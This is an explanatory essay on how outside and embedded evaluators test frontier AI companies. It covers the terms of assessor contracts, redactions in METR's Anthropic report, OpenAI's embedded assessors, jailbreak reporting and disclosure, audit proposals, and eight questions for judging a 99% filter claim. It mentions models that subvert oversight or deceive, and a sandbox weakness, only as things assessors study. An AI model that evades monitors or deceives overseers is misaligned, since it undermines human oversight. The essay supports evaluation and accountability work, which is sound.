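An outside assessor's contract terms can matter as much as its skill. OpenAI's 2025 article includes extracts from its agreements with outside assessors. The agreements required written approval before assessors published anything, and they treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the agreements' own terms as confidential. OpenAI says it offers to pay every assessor, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient.

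The right to approve publications also means that the published reports could be misleading as a group even if each one were honest, for example if a company approved nine favourable reports and blocked one bad one. Nothing in the article suggests that OpenAI has done this, but readers of the published reports couldn't tell if it had.

Government testing may be voluntary too. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. In December a British minister wrote, in the parliamentary answer *USA: Anthropic* (UK Parliament, 2026), that the AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". Both can be true if the Institute tests many leading models but not all of them, so outsiders should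 ask which ones it did not test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation itself, but the argument seems right, because the weak points were the sandbox and the response to alerts, and a tester who sees only the final model can't examine either.

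Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Six METR staff can work in Anthropic's offices with its hardware and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company can require redactions in predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. But Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories, as the governance adviser Neely (2026) points out in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*.

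METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was an early test of how redaction works in practice. It covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it contains little about safeguards. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one Neely describes. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

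The access was still valuable because, without someone on the inside, outsiders couldn't have known that an accurate public statement gave a misleading impression. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, though the company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

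A British parliamentary committee then asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request seems reasonable, since a committee can read a document without publishing it.

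Redactions don't always hide this much. METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI produced the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors in November. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

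| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks without payment, and no published results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitors | METR sets the priorities within an agreed scope |
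| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

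Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will go further and report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Every assessor should do this, so that readers know what the assessor couldn't examine.

These assessments focus on how models behave during training and inside the company, so they won't reveal much about whether a filter stops the public from misusing a product. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that does include tests of safeguards. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, for the work, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

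Bad news from an embedded evaluator deserves more weight than good news, because dependence gives the evaluator reasons to soften criticism and few reasons to invent it. Some critics think embedded evaluators are too dependent to be useful. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but METR did publish an awkward fact about the August estimate and told readers how much evidence was missing.

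### Reporting a jailbreak

People without a contract who find a jailbreak often have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of weapons-related jailbreaks only from people they have admitted to their bounty programmes. The secrecy agreements for those programmes don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

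Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let secrecy agreements cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a waiting period. They want developers to publish their rules for grading severity and independent experts to hear appeals. Crosman (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* that in June 2026 the US government acted on a jailbreak risk that Anthropic called minimal. Outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right, and published grading rules would have helped.

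For the longer term, the two propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak, warn every affected company at once, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released a tool that sends reports about AI to the existing centre, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

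The risk of helping attackers is a decisive reason to withhold working prompts, at least until the developer has fixed the problem, but a much weaker reason to withhold statistics. A reader can learn that a serious jailbreak existed and that the fix took nine days without learning how the jailbreak worked. Statistics might direct some attackers to the weakest model, but attackers can already find it by trying several.

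Outsiders should also ask what kind of secret a company is protecting. White's letter justified the redactions by citing competitors and didn't mention attackers. Commercial secrecy may be legitimate, but it is a poor reason to withhold evidence from a regulator or parliamentary committee that can keep it confidential.

### Audits and legal powers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular audits in which independent experts use confidential information to check a company's safety claims and practices. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for leading AI systems generally. Under the second, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more access and rely less on what the company tells them. Only the fourth could rule out significant deception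 by the company, and neither it nor the third is feasible yet.

The proposal tries to make auditors less dependent on the companies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry, and another body would audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who have relevant experience but stand to benefit from more auditing.

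In the European Union, some checks no longer require a developer's consent. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include refusing access for an evaluation. To use these powers well, it still needs people who can recognise a bad test.

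Meeting a standard can also become a formality. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, they would let auditors choose their own measures, protect the criteria from gaming, and have findings lapse when the product changes. These precautions are sensible, but a company could satisfy them all on paper. A rough check is whether any developer ever fails. If every developer passes every year while outsiders keep breaking the products, the audits probably aren't finding much.

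### Eight questions about the 99% filter

Anyone who reads that a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests could put these questions to the developer.

1. Who wrote the harmful requests? The claim is more believable if specialists in the threat wrote them, compared them with real misuse and kept them from the people who built the filter. It is less believable if they came from an old public list full of openly criminal wording.

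2. Could the attackers adapt, and how long did they try? Hundreds of hours from skilled people who knew how the filter worked would be good evidence, especially if they had stopped finding new ways through. One pass through a fixed list says little about a determined attacker.

3. What is the 99% a percentage of? If 99 out of 100 attackers never got what they wanted, however often they tried, the filter is strong. If 99 out of 100 messages failed, most persistent attackers may still have succeeded.

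4. What can the model do without the filter? If it gives attackers hardly any help, the filter prevents hardly any harm. A dangerous model gives the filter more to prevent, but it also makes the remaining 1% more worrying.

5. How many harmless requests does the filter block? A low rate on real traffic makes the 99% more impressive. A developer that gives no figure may have a filter that blocks nearly everything.

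6. Does the figure apply to every version on sale today? Confidence should drop if the developer tested only its own app, or tested a model that it has since replaced.

7. Where do blocked people go? The filter probably reduces harm if comparable help is hard to find, or if bans and police referrals make people give up. If a free open-weight model is just as useful to them, it may reduce harm very little. Many developers won't know, and it is a good sign if they admit it.

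8. Who checked the result, and what would have happened if it had been bad? The best answer names an outside team that was free to publish and to list what it couldn't see, and a score, fixed in advance, that would have stopped the release. A past launch that the developer delayed because of such a score would be more convincing still.
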